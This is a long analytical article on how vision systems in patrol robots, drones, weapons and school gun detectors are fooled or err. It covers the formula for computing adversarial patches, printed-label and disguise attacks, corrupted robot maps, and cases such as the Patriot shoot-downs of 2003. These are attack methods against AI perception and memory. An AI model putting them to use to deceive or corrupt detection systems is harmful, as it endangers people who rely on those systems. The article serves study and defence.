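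A person watching the video would have caught all of them, because boxes and fir trees do not normally cross a road. A simple movement alarm like the one on the Ukrainian Droid would have caught them too. The robot failed because it looked only for people of a familiar kind.

This is a single story about one system, and it gives no error rate. Futurism adds that the date of the trial is unclear, so DARPA may have fixed the problem since. Adding somersaults to the training images would probably stop that trick from working, but the next group of Marines could try something else. These Marines needed no technical skill, although they had an advantage over a real enemy because they had helped with the training for six days and probably had a good idea of what the training data contained.

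### Patterns computed to mislead a model

An adversarial pattern is a printed pattern or shape that someone has computed to make a model misname or overlook an object. The basic idea fits in one formula:

p* = argmaxₚ E [ error( f( t(p) ) ) ]

Here p is a pattern, f is the model, and t is a viewing condition, meaning a particular distance, angle and light. E is the average over many viewing conditions. The best pattern, p*, makes the average error as large as possible. "Error" can mean the probability the model gives to a chosen wrong label, or the drop in its score for the real object.

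A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, so a program can use calculus to work out how a small colour change at any point in the pattern would affect the error. The program makes many such changes, each increasing the average error slightly. The result often looks like meaningless blotches to a person.

Averaging over viewpoints makes the pattern useful outside a computer. Earlier patterns could fool a model on one fixed image, but often stopped working when the camera moved. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced the averaging in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* and used it to colour a 3D-printed turtle. They had picked "rifle" at random as the wrong name for the model to give. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the model classified the turtle as a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong name 16 times and was right twice. It had classified an ordinary printed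 turtle correctly every time.

A second object, a baseball coloured to pass for an espresso, fooled the model less often. The model answered "espresso" in 59 photographs, gave another wrong name in 31 and was right in 10. The researchers who made both objects had full access to the model, and the model only had to name what was in the picture, not find it in a busy scene.

A turtle that passes for a rifle would cause a false alarm. An attacker could use the same formula to look for a pattern that makes a weapon pass for something harmless.

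### How well printed patterns work

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports the test closest to a patrol robot's situation. A car moved at about 7 km/h towards a pedestrian with a sheet of A4 paper on his chest, from 20 metres away until it reached him. With a blank sheet, the detector found him with a confidence score above 0.9. With the computed pattern, it failed completely. The result with the blank sheet rules out the simpler explanation that the paper hid part of his body. However, the researchers call this a simple test, and they could not keep the background, weather and light exactly the same between recordings.

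In other tests, distance weakened the effect. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes a trial of 30 patterns photographed at several distances and angles and in different light. The detector's accuracy rose from 60 to 85 out of 100 as the distance grew to 9 metres, and it also rose in brighter light. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that a pattern worn by a person worked best at only 1 to 1.5 metres, based on 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle.

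*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) found the same general decline, but with sudden spikes at some distances, which the researchers suspect came from lighting and the camera's processing. An army therefore cannot test a pattern at two distances and assume that the results in between will follow a straight line.

Angle matters as well, because a flat pattern looks squashed from the side. *CDUPatch* (2025) reports that a pattern on a vehicle worked reliably up to about 50 degrees from straight on. The pattern also fooled detectors for ordinary and infrared images, so adding a thermal camera to a robot does not guarantee that the robot will detect a disguise that fools its ordinary camera.

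Two studies from June 2026 looked at targets seen from the air. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put printed patterns on and around real cars. From about 40 metres up, a pattern on the roof lowered the detector's average score to between 20 and 34 per cent of normal, even when the car was moving. Patterns on the ground around the car, which had done best in some of the computer tests, lowered it only to 43 per cent in one trial and 75 per cent in another. From about 60 metres, the roof pattern lowered the score to 21 per cent of normal in one test in the shade, but only to 75 per cent in one test in the sun.

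These are average scores, not the share of cars missed. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the pattern cuts this to a third, or 0.3, the detector will miss the car with a cut-off of 0.5 but still detect it with a cut-off of 0.2.

Computing the pattern also helps less than it first seems. In Woo and Lee's computer tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered the detector's accuracy from 56 to 20 on the 0-to-100 scale, and the computed pattern lowered it to 6. Someone who knew nothing about the model would have got most of the benefit by covering a car roof with any busy pattern.

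In the other study, *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed clothing for soldiers that confuses detectors while keeping to military colours such as jungle green and desert yellow. In simulation, the detector they designed it against missed the wearer 93 per cent of the time, and seven others missed the wearer 40 to 96 per cent of the time. When they designed the clothing against a different detector, the other seven missed the wearer 14 to 79 per cent of the time. They then printed a shirt and trousers, used a drone to film a person wearing them, and report that the pattern still worked as the pose, angle and distance changed.

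*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) also starts from a fixed set of camouflage colours, but it explicitly does not claim that the patterns would hide anyone in practice. Such a claim would first require tests of printing, colour accuracy and the way cloth folds.

In the trial of 30 patterns, two defence programs that find and remove suspicious patterns before detection also worked against printed ones. A third sometimes misidentified people as patterns, which caused detection errors. On a patrol robot, this could make the detector miss a person who was not trying to hide.

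### Zebra trucks and tyres on wings

Armies already disguise equipment from image-recognition software, mostly with much cruder methods. In June 2026, pictures appeared of Russian military trucks with bold black-and-white stripes. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, experts said the stripes were meant to confuse the AI in Ukrainian drones, which were attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. The operator of one of these drones, the US-made Hornet, reportedly selects a target, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then attacks it.

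The paint relies on the same idea as the Marines' somersaults. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that it makes a truck look unlike the images the software learned from. He expects any one design to work only briefly, because the drone's developers can retrain the software on thousands of images of painted trucks. The Russians can then change the paint. A truck with a swirling design has already appeared, and a spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed defence technology initiative, said that Ukraine was "continuously adapting too".

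The stripes may also have little effect on thermal cameras, according to analysts cited in Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems*, and a human operator can spot a striped truck more easily than a green one. The paint therefore helps only if software does the searching and nobody carefully checks what it doesn't flag.

In an earlier case, images from 2023 showed Russian military aircraft with car tyres on their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. RFE/RL points out that this could matter for a missile that identifies its target from images in the last part of its flight. Russia has also tried to create false alarms by painting outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to draw missiles onto empty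 concrete.

These cases show that an army at war considers the software worth fooling, but not how often it succeeds, since neither side has published success rates. Such rates can be hard to establish even long afterwards. The zebra paint copies the "dazzle" camouflage of First World War ships, and Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) gives figures from a British analysis of 1918. Submarines attacked painted ships on 1.47 per cent of sailings and unpainted ships on 1.12 per cent, which suggests that the paint did not help them avoid attack. But among ships hit by torpedoes, 43 per cent of the painted ones sank, against 54 per cent of the others. American figures look better for the paint, with 18 painted merchant ships sunk and 78 unpainted ones, but they mean little without the number of each kind at sea.

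### RAND's case that the danger is overstated

The main argument against worrying about adversarial patterns is in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, published by the American research organisation RAND. It concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. The study covered a scenario in which an enemy tries to hide a valuable vehicle from aircraft and other intelligence sensors, but it did not examine decoys.

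One experiment tested how much attackers need to know about a model to fool it. A simple model correctly identified 73 per cent of a set of tiny test images. Attackers with a full copy of the model altered the images and cut this to 8 per cent. Attackers who knew neither the model's design nor its training images, and had to build a substitute, still cut it to 18 per cent. Secrecy therefore helped the defender only slightly. But these attackers could alter every pixel, which an attacker on a road cannot do, and the researchers warn that other models may give different results.

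Printed patterns that had cut detection almost to zero on a computer worked less well in the field test. The team designed the patterns with full knowledge of three detectors and put them on a Jeep and along its route. A drone filmed the Jeep from altitudes of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres) as it drove through high desert and past dense foliage. The patterns interfered with the detectors at low altitude but stopped working above roughly 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer capture them clearly. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at the distances from which military aircraft operate.

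Woo and Lee's results at 40 and 60 metres show that 30 metres is not a fixed limit. A pattern's effect depends on how much of its detail reaches the detector, which varies with the pattern's size, the camera and the distance. This weakens RAND's argument as it applies to patrol robots, because a robot checking a roadside object may be only a few metres away, where several of the later tests found patterns most effective.

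RAND's team also argue that video gives the detector many chances. Even if a pattern works in 99 per cent of frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second should still detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This calculation assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, as the researchers say in a note. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next, and in the A4 test the detector did not succeed in any frame.

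They also argue that a defender can adapt once it discovers an attack. In a simulated radar test, reflectors on vehicles lowered a detector's accuracy from 57 to 32 on the 0-to-100 scale, and retraining raised it to 56. But the researchers acknowledge that an attack is hard to discover when it makes a system miss things.

They also recommend combining different sensors, since a printed pattern that fools a camera will not fool radar. This advice still holds for radar and laser scanners, though *CDUPatch* has since shown that one pattern can defeat ordinary and infrared cameras together. Simple voting among sensors may not be enough. RAND gives the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, although no deception was involved. Two of the car's three kinds of sensor failed to identify her correctly. In the last 5.6 seconds, the software changed its classification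 of her at least six times, each time discarding its record of her earlier movement.

The study's most convincing point is that an enemy can often get the same result more easily with ordinary concealment, which works against people as well as software and requires no knowledge of the model. RAND still urged the Pentagon to reproduce new attacks for itself, and DARPA's SABER programme has since taken on that work.

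### What each disguise demands of the enemy

Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle. Woo and Lee used a single consumer graphics card. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 20,000 simulated images and one data-centre processor to create its vehicle patterns, but tested the printed versions only on 1:24 scale model cars. Getting hold of the model the robot uses, or a similar one, is harder, and so is placing the pattern where the robot will see it from a suitable distance and angle. An attacker could get the model from a captured robot, but would still have to solve the placement problem.

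The table compares the disguises. The entries for time are rough estimates.

| Disguise | Knowledge of the model | Time | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object missing from the list | None, if it happens by luck | None | A place on the robot's route | Nothing extra |
| Unfamiliar movement or covering | A rough idea of the training images | Minutes | A way to approach the robot | Almost nothing |
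| Adversarial pattern | A copy of the model or a similar one | Days or longer, with testing | A spot close to the camera and at a good angle | A graphics card and printing |
| Paint or tyres on equipment | A rough idea of the training images | Hours, repeated after each retraining | Only the enemy's own equipment | Low |

A written label is about as cheap as a cardboard box, but it works only on models that can read text. An enemy who knows little about a robot would therefore do better to start with an unfamiliar shape or covering, which might fool a detector whether or not it can read text.

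People easily see through the cheap disguises, a drawback that the table leaves out. Anyone watching the video would notice a walking fir tree or a zebra-striped truck. Yan and colleagues chose military colours to fool the software without alerting a person. The effort an enemy needs therefore depends partly on whether anyone is watching.

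## How a wrong name becomes a missed bomb

Tests with the SCAM photographs measured how often a written word changes a model's answer, but a wrong answer does harm only once the robot stores it, acts on it later or passes it on to others. The clearest evidence on storage comes from a May 2026 experiment with a household robot.

### A false name in the map

Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, told a robot in simulated furnished homes to fetch a named object, such as a cup, and deliver it elsewhere in the home. In each run they placed one sticker, printed with the object's name, on a flat surface along the robot's expected path. The sticker was closer to the starting point than the real object, so the robot would usually come across it first.

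A program called DETIC located the objects in each image. CLIP then scored the similarity between a cropped picture of each object and the requested name. The robot accepted the object with the highest score if that score was above 0.28. Without stickers, the right object scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. A sticker with the requested name on it scored about as high as the right object, so no cut-off could accept one and reject the other.

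The robot then stored the name in a three-dimensional map of the home, made up of 5-centimetre cubes. Its planning software used this map at every later step and never rechecked the name. In several runs, the robot detected the sticker, explored elsewhere for some seconds, and then went back to pick it up. The sticker was in view again by then, but the robot still relied on the false name in its map.

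Even without stickers, the robot completed only 10 of the 1,199 tasks in the full test set. It never found the object in 860 tasks, failed to pick it up or carry it to the destination in 280, and failed only when putting it down in 49. Iranmanesh and Liu kept only the 59 tasks in which the robot had carried the object to the destination, so that they could attribute any new mistake to the sticker.

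With the sticker in place, the robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of the 59 runs, or 67.8 per cent. In 37 runs it took the sticker itself. In the other three it took a knife in front of a partly hidden sticker, because the word was visible in the background of the cropped picture. The robot delivered the wrong object in seven of the 40 runs. In the 19 runs where the attack failed, the sticker never scored above 0.28. The researchers attributed these low scores to poor viewing angles, obstructions and bad cropping.

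### What carries over to a patrol

The 67.8 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often a real patrol robot would fail. It comes from only 59 runs, all in simulation. By the usual statistical formula, 40 out of 59 is compatible with a true rate from about 55 to 78 per cent. More importantly, Iranmanesh and Liu introduced the weakness whose effects they measured. The original robot named objects with DETIC alone, which written words do not affect, and they added CLIP so that the attack could work. They defend this on the grounds that other robots use CLIP, and they first fooled one of those, a navigation system called EmbCLIP, in its own tasks.

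The sticker also made the robot find a cup where there was none, which is the opposite of missing a mislabelled bomb. For a robot searching for bombs, the equivalent would be a false alarm caused by the word "bomb" on a rock. To hide a real bomb, a "soccer ball" label has to push the bomb's score below the cut-off. In this design a small drop might be enough, since the right object never scored more than 0.02 above the cut-off.

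A patrol robot that stores the name "ball" for a point beside the road, and plans its later passes from that record, has the same problem as the household robot, but its error is harder to catch. One fix that Iranmanesh and Liu propose is to run the recogniser again when the household robot returns to pick up the sticker, but a patrol robot has no reason to return to something it has recorded as a ball.

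Their other two proposals suit a patrol better, though they tested none of the three. The robot could store a name only after seeing the object from several angles, or it could treat any name as unconfirmed when the picture contains printed text. A label readable from every side would get past the first check but not the second.

### How a street gets marked as clear

A robot judges ground to be clear by looking many times and finding nothing, because a detector can't recognise "clear" the way it recognises a truck. *SAFARI* (Kafkasyali, Toader and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot, built with funding from the Swiss defence procurement agency armasuisse, that explores an area and sorts the ground into dangerous, observed to be safe, and not yet observed.

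For each small patch of ground, the map keeps two running totals. H grows when the detector finds a dangerous object there, and M grows when the robot looks at the patch and the detector finds nothing. The map then uses the ratio

q = H / (H + M)

Both totals start at 1, so ground the robot has never seen has a ratio of one half. A look that finds nothing adds at most 0.9 to M, and less if the patch is far away or the robot is moving fast. After ten looks that each add the full 0.9, M is 10 and q has fallen to 1/11, about 9 per cent. The map updates twice a second, so this can take as little as five seconds.

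The quantity q estimates the chance that the next look will produce a detection. Kafkasyali and colleagues warn that it is not the probability of a hazard. If a disguise fools the detector every time, q falls at the same rate over the bomb as over bare ground.

To conclude that an area is clear when its detector finds nothing, the robot would need an estimate of how often the detector misses things. The detector gives a confidence score for what it finds but no figure for what it misses, so the researchers instead used a rule that an object of a given size should be visible from a given distance. But even at the best distance, the detector found bottles in only 52 per cent of frames and orange hazard plates in 25 per cent.

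The robot ran 11 missions at three outdoor sites, looking for objects such as bottles, cans, hazard plates and bags. On average it covered 98.7 per cent of the ground it could reach. In the three missions that used the standard settings, it found 14 of 17 objects.

Coverage was a poor guide to how many objects the robot found. Two missions on the same road each covered 99.9 per cent of it. The robot found all eight objects when the map was set for small objects, but only four when it was set for large ones, although that mission finished 23 per cent sooner. Near a collapsed building, one run found only one object out of four but covered 100 per cent of the area, so a commander who saw only the coverage figure would have rated that run as the better one.

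None of these objects was an explosive, and nobody was trying to fool the robot. But its detector searches for object names that a user types in, and written labels can affect detectors of this type.

### Who reads the map next

In *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (2025), Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues from the University of Pennsylvania and the US Army Research Laboratory had a drone scout for a ground robot. The drone named the objects and roads below it and sent the ground robot a list of names, positions and connecting routes. After ten minutes the list took up about 40 kilobytes, small enough to send whenever the two machines came within radio range.

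In a mock response to a chemical spill, the ground robot succeeded in five of six attempts with the drone's map and in none of three without any map. But the map's list of objects is small because it leaves out the pictures. A robot that receives only "ball" and a set of coordinates cannot tell that the ball has writing on it or looks like an artillery shell.

The drone had marked some buildings as roads, but the ground robot often detected these errors when it arrived and changed its route. It could do this by comparing the map's entries with its own camera view, a check that doesn't work when an entry is missing. In a search for people, the ground robot correctly identified five but failed to register another who was in its camera's view, so the shared map contained nothing that would have sent anyone back to that spot.

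The ground robot also sent its operator short written reports, including one that a parking lot had "no construction activity". Such a report is hard to question because it omits how far away the robot was, how long it looked and which objects its detector could name. If the same robot reported "no explosives" on a street, soldiers reading the report could not tell whether it had searched carefully or made a quick pass with a detector that had no name for the bomb.

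Soldiers and deminers already use maps of this kind. *AI-powered drones deliver 800% productivity surge in Ukraine demining surveys* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reports that software in Ukraine turns AI detections from drone images into maps that guide demining teams. If three vehicles plan their routes from one "clear" entry in a shared military map such as Ukraine's Delta, it can look as though all three independently found the road clear, although only one of them scanned it.

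The entry can also be wrong when the recognition was right. Popular Science gives the example of a scout that works out its position from a nearby phone mast. An enemy feeds it a false position, so it marks the wrong street as safe. The scout may have been right that the street it inspected was safe, but the soldiers walk down a different one.

Security researchers treat such errors as a class of attack. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) lists maps and logs among the stores an attacker can corrupt, and the effects last because the robot keeps planning from the corrupted data. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) adds that a corrupted memory can make one robot repeat an unsafe action and cause further failures in a group. Much of the evidence for this comes from software agents built on language models, so researchers can still only guess how quickly a false "clear" would spread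 among real patrol robots.

### When the robot should raise an alarm

An alarm at the first look would stop all of this, so the army's choice of alarm threshold matters a lot. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is the standard source for setting the threshold according to how much harm a missed bomb and a false alarm would each do.

Let p be the probability that an object is a bomb, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a missed bomb. If the robot raises an alarm, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

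p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The 5 per cent threshold from the earlier examples is right if a missed bomb is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, because 1 / (1 + 19) is 0.05. Most armies would put the ratio much higher. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold drops to about 0.1 per cent.

The formula needs a real probability, and a model's confidence score may not be one. The documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, says that a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is will be safe only if the model's scores can be read as probabilities and the data are representative. Training images for a bomb detector are rarely representative, because bombs appear in them far more often than on real roads.

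Suppose half of the training images showed bombs and the model gives an object a score of 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1. On a road where 1 object in 10,000 is a bomb, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09 per cent. If the alarm threshold is 0.1 per cent, this falls just below it and the robot should not raise an alarm, even though the operator's screen shows 90 per cent.

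An army that worries about disguises can lower the threshold further, but any object on this road has a 0.01 per cent chance of being a bomb before the robot has examined it. If the threshold is below that, the robot has to stop for every object it cannot positively clear.

### One bomb in 10,000 objects

Suppose a patrol checks 2,000 objects a day on the same road and passes a bomb once every five days on average. Its detector catches 95 per cent of bombs and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of harmless objects, which would be very good performance. The detector would produce about 20 false alarms a day and one real alarm about every five days, so only about one alarm in 106 would be real.

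The chance that any given alarm is a real bomb is therefore slightly under 1 per cent. By Elkan's rule, stopping for an alarm is worthwhile only if a missed bomb does more harm than about 105 false alarms, which is almost certainly true of a bomb that could kill several people.

Now suppose the enemy disguises every bomb and detection falls to 40 per cent. All figures below are invented or calculated from invented ones.

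| | No bombs disguised | Every bomb disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs detected | 95% | 40% |
| False alarms a day | 20 | 20 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 106 | 1 in 251 |
| Average time between missed bombs | 100 days | About 8 days |
| Chance that an object passed as harmless is a bomb | 1 in 198,000 | 1 in 16,500 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.00% | 98.99% |

The patrol now misses bombs 12 times as often, but its overall accuracy has dropped by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Harmless objects make up 9,999 of every 10,000 cases, so overall accuracy depends almost entirely on how the robot classifies them. A robot that never raised an alarm would be 99.99 per cent accurate, which is higher than the accuracy in either column.

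The soldiers would have trouble noticing the change, because alarms would fall only from about 20.2 a day to 20.1. They would find fewer real bombs, but that could just as well mean that the enemy was planting fewer.

Reporting the detection rate for bombs alone is better, but that average can mislead too. If testers disguise one bomb in ten, the detector in this example finds 89.5 per cent of all the bombs (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40). On the road, the enemy decides how many bombs to disguise, and the detection rate will be lower if that share is more than one in ten.

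Disguising every bomb is the worst case. If the enemy disguised only half of them, the patrol would miss one about every 15 days, which is still more than six times as often as with no disguises.

### How well detectors find real mines

The best recent figures come from *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026), which compared 35 versions of nine kinds of detector on low-altitude colour images. The targets were inert or replica mines of two small types, lying on the surface. The researchers trained all of the detectors on images from Italy, then tested them on other Italian images and on images from the United States, where the ground, the camera angle and the look of the mines were different.

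The detectors found between 70 and 85 per cent of the mines in the Italian images, and between 18 and 68 per cent in the American ones. The table gives four of the 35.

| Detector | Mines found, Italy | Mines found, US | Share of US detections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 84.7% | 39.7% | 45.9% |
| RT-DETR-XLarge | 70.2% | 18.4% | 54.0% |
| D-FINE-XLarge | 76.4% | 36.1% | 97.8% |
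| RF-DETR-Large | 80.5% | 67.5% | 88.3% |

YOLOv12-Small found the most mines of any detector in Italy, but only about 40 per cent of the mines in the United States. That is the same rate as in the invented example, although nobody had disguised anything. The 95 per cent in that example looks high, since no detector reached it even on familiar ground.

D-FINE-XLarge would be the easiest model to trust by mistake. When it marked a mine in the American images, it was almost always right, so soldiers who checked its alarms would come to rely on it. But it missed nearly two out of three mines, and soldiers could not discover this by checking alarms.

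RF-DETR-Large held up best but processed only about 22 images a second on a powerful data-centre chip, compared with about 400 for YOLOv12-Small. A patrol robot's onboard computer would be slower still. In several model families, a smaller version found more of the American mines than a larger one.

These rates count each appearance of a mine in a single image. A robot driving past gets many images of the same mine and may do better, though a detector often makes the same error in successive images. Lekhak and colleagues used Italian images to set each detector's cut-off, balancing misses against false alarms. A lower cut-off would find more mines but raise more false alarms, and they say that anyone using such a detector in the field should choose the cut-off according to the risk. They conclude that the results support using cameras to decide where to inspect first, but not letting the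 software declare an area safe.

A camera also has limits that no detector can fix. *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (Baur, Lekhak and colleagues, 2026) compared nine kinds of sensor over a test field in Oklahoma, where the Demining Research Community had laid out 150 mines and other munitions. The study tested the sensors, not AI. In colour images, 94.8 per cent of the items on the surface showed up as something unusual, but only 45.4 per cent were distinctive enough to identify. Only ground-penetrating radar detected buried plastic items, finding 55.6 per cent from a cart and 18.2 per cent from a drone. This suggests that a ground robot could have an advantage if it carried the radar close to the soil.

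Armies publish much less. The UK government's *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military personnel* describes a trial lasting several weeks in which British Army bomb-disposal troops used AI to search drone data for dozens of replica mines. It calls the trial a success but gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. No public test appears to have measured how often a patrol robot finds deliberately disguised explosives, so the 40 per cent in the worked example could be too high or too low.

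## How a wrong name becomes a wrongful attack, and who answers for it

A missed bomb can kill without any further mistake because the robot drives on, but a false alarm hurts someone only if people or software act on it. With an armed robot, the software first detects something and identifies it, say as a person with a rifle. Someone must then judge whether that person is a lawful target, and someone with authority must give permission before the weapon fires.

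People take the last three steps with a remotely controlled robot, but an autonomous weapon, once someone switches it on, selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who switched it on may not know whom it will hit, or when or where.

### Why "person with a rifle" is not enough

Even when the robot correctly names what it sees, an attack may be unlawful. A person carrying a rifle may be an enemy fighter, a soldier from the robot's own side, a warehouse guard, a farmer, or an enemy about to surrender. These people can look much the same in a single camera frame.

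Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector is right 90 per cent of the time when it reports a person with a rifle. Suppose also that 70 per cent of the people who carry rifles near this post are enemy fighters, and that 95 per cent of those fighters are neither surrendering nor badly wounded. The chance that the robot has found a lawful target is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 60 per cent. A perfect detector would raise this only to 66.5 per cent, because better recognition of rifles doesn't reduce the doubt about who the person is and what they intend to do.

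A lawful target can also be unlawful to attack at that moment, for example if a school bus is passing behind it.

### A snack bag and a clarinet

Gun detectors in American schools show how quickly a wrong name can bring armed people. These systems search video from ordinary security cameras for weapons. In October 2025, Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, when police arrived, pointed guns at him and handcuffed him. They found only a Doritos bag, according to The Baltimore Banner. The school's detector, made by Omnilert, had flagged the bag as a possible gun. Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School* reports that Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and how Allen was holding it.

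The school district's security staff looked at the image, saw no weapon and cancelled the alert. But the principal didn't know they had cancelled it and told the school's resource officer, who called the local police, according to Tsui and Sottile in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*.

In the second case, the human check failed. On 9 December 2025, a detector made by ZeroEyes flagged a student's clarinet as a gun at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. ZeroEyes employs people with military or police experience to review each image before it sends an alert, and they passed this one on. The school went into lockdown and an officer searched the classrooms. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) reports that dispatchers then told him that, on a closer look at the image, the supposed rifle might be a band instrument, and he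 found the student in the band room.

The reviewers had some excuse, because the student was wearing camouflage and a tactical vest and holding the clarinet like a shouldered rifle, according to the police report obtained by WKMG News 6 (*Why AI, and a student with a clarinet*, 2025). The image didn't show that it was a themed dress-up day, but anyone at the school could have told them.

Neither company accepted that its process had failed. Omnilert said that the process had "functioned as intended", and ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post that sending police was better than not sending them. This position is reasonable if a false alarm causes only a few minutes of disruption, since the rule for setting an alarm threshold then gives a very low one, but much less reasonable if a false alarm ends with guns pointed at a teenager. Chad Marlow, who studies school security at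 the American Civil Liberties Union, also doubts how independent the reviewers can be, arguing that someone who hears that a computer has found a gun, and that seconds may matter, will lean towards calling the object a weapon.

ZeroEyes says its product has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. That figure doesn't show how reliable an alert is without the number of false alarms over the same period.

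The same software was also meant for patrol robots. In July 2022, the US Air Force gave ZeroEyes a grant to develop gun detection for ground robots at Minot Air Force Base, which houses nuclear missiles and B-52 bombers. If the robot spotted a brandished gun, it would try to delay and disorient the person with strobe lights and sirens until guards arrived, according to Ball (2022), in *AI-Powered Automated Gun Detection for UGVs*. An officer at the base expected the alert to reach the guards within three to five seconds. ZeroEyes already had a grant for similar work at Ellsworth Air Force Base.

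An unarmed robot can start a wrongful attack by giving armed people a false identification. Strobes and sirens are not lethal, but the guards would arrive expecting a gunman, as the police did in Maryland and Florida. A research grant doesn't show that either base went on to use the robots.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The best-documented military precedent involved radar instead of cameras, and no attempt at deception. The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computers identify aircraft and missiles and can recommend or control the launch of interceptors. On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that attacks air defences. The soldiers fired in what they thought was self-defence and killed both crew members.

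Kelsey Atherton, the journalist behind the soccer-ball example, describes the causes in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The battery never registered the signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery, and they knew less than they should have about what was flying around them. Either the signal or the missing equipment could have exposed the wrong name before the launch.

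In the other fatal case, a Patriot system classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. The operator agreed "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", according to a 2019 report from the Center for Naval Analyses, and the pilot died. The operator's approval therefore provided no check on the computer's classification.

The army had sent the Patriots to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks. The first 30 days of combat included nine ballistic missile attacks that the Patriots might have had to counter, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If every flight had passed a battery and the system had mistaken only 1 in 10,000 for a missile, it would still have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real attacks. The two fatal mistakes are about one for every 20,000 flights. A test with a few hundred aircraft would almost certainly not have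 revealed an error that rare.

The US Army later changed its rules so that, by about 2020, soldiers could engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire. They could still choose automatic mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically did.

This leaves a gap, because which rule applies depends on the system's own classification. In 2003 the computers classified both aircraft as missiles, and the same mistake under the new rules could still lead to an automatic launch. An armed patrol robot that needed permission to fire at people but not at vehicles would have the same problem, because it could fire without permission at a person its detector had labelled as a vehicle.

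The Patriot soldiers fired quickly because they thought they were about to die. A patrol robot has no one on board, so if it holds fire and the threat is real, the army loses a machine rather than a crew. Larry Lewis, who wrote the 2019 report, argues that an uncrewed system can therefore wait or move closer until it is clear whether there is a threat.

### Braking for things that aren't there

Armies publish little about how often their AI fails, but US regulators require companies to report crashes that happen while a car's self-driving software is running. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, Missy Cummings (2026), a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, used these reports to sort San Francisco's 2023 self-driving crashes into four groups.

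| Type of crash | Share |
|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% |
| Missed detection | 10% |
| Planning mistake | 7% |

In the largest group, the car braked hard for an obstacle that apparently wasn't there, and the vehicle behind hit the car. Nobody knows what causes these false detections, though shadows and low sun are suspected. Cummings knows of no way to prevent them.

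The 50 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. She calls these false detections only "possible". About 30 per cent of crashes between human drivers are also rear-end collisions, so some of the cases may have had ordinary causes. The figures are also shares of crashes, not crash rates, and they don't show how often a car brakes for nothing, because most of the time nobody is close enough behind to hit it.

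Still, they suggest that false alarms deserve at least as much attention as missed objects. Cummings writes that developers had expected missed detections and planning mistakes, but that the other two groups, which made up 83 per cent of the crashes, emerged only on real roads. She argues from this that military AI needs physical testing. An armed robot might respond to a false detection by shooting, whereas a self-driving car can respond by stopping.

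One crash in the second group shows how a correct identification can go out of date. In late 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise self-driving car. The car detected her correctly and braked, but still hit her, and she ended up underneath it, where it had no sensors. It no longer took her into account and pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

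An armed robot could make a similar mistake with a soldier it had correctly identified as an enemy. If he fell wounded behind a wall, or dropped his rifle while something blocked the camera, a system that kept the name it first gave him would still treat him as a target.

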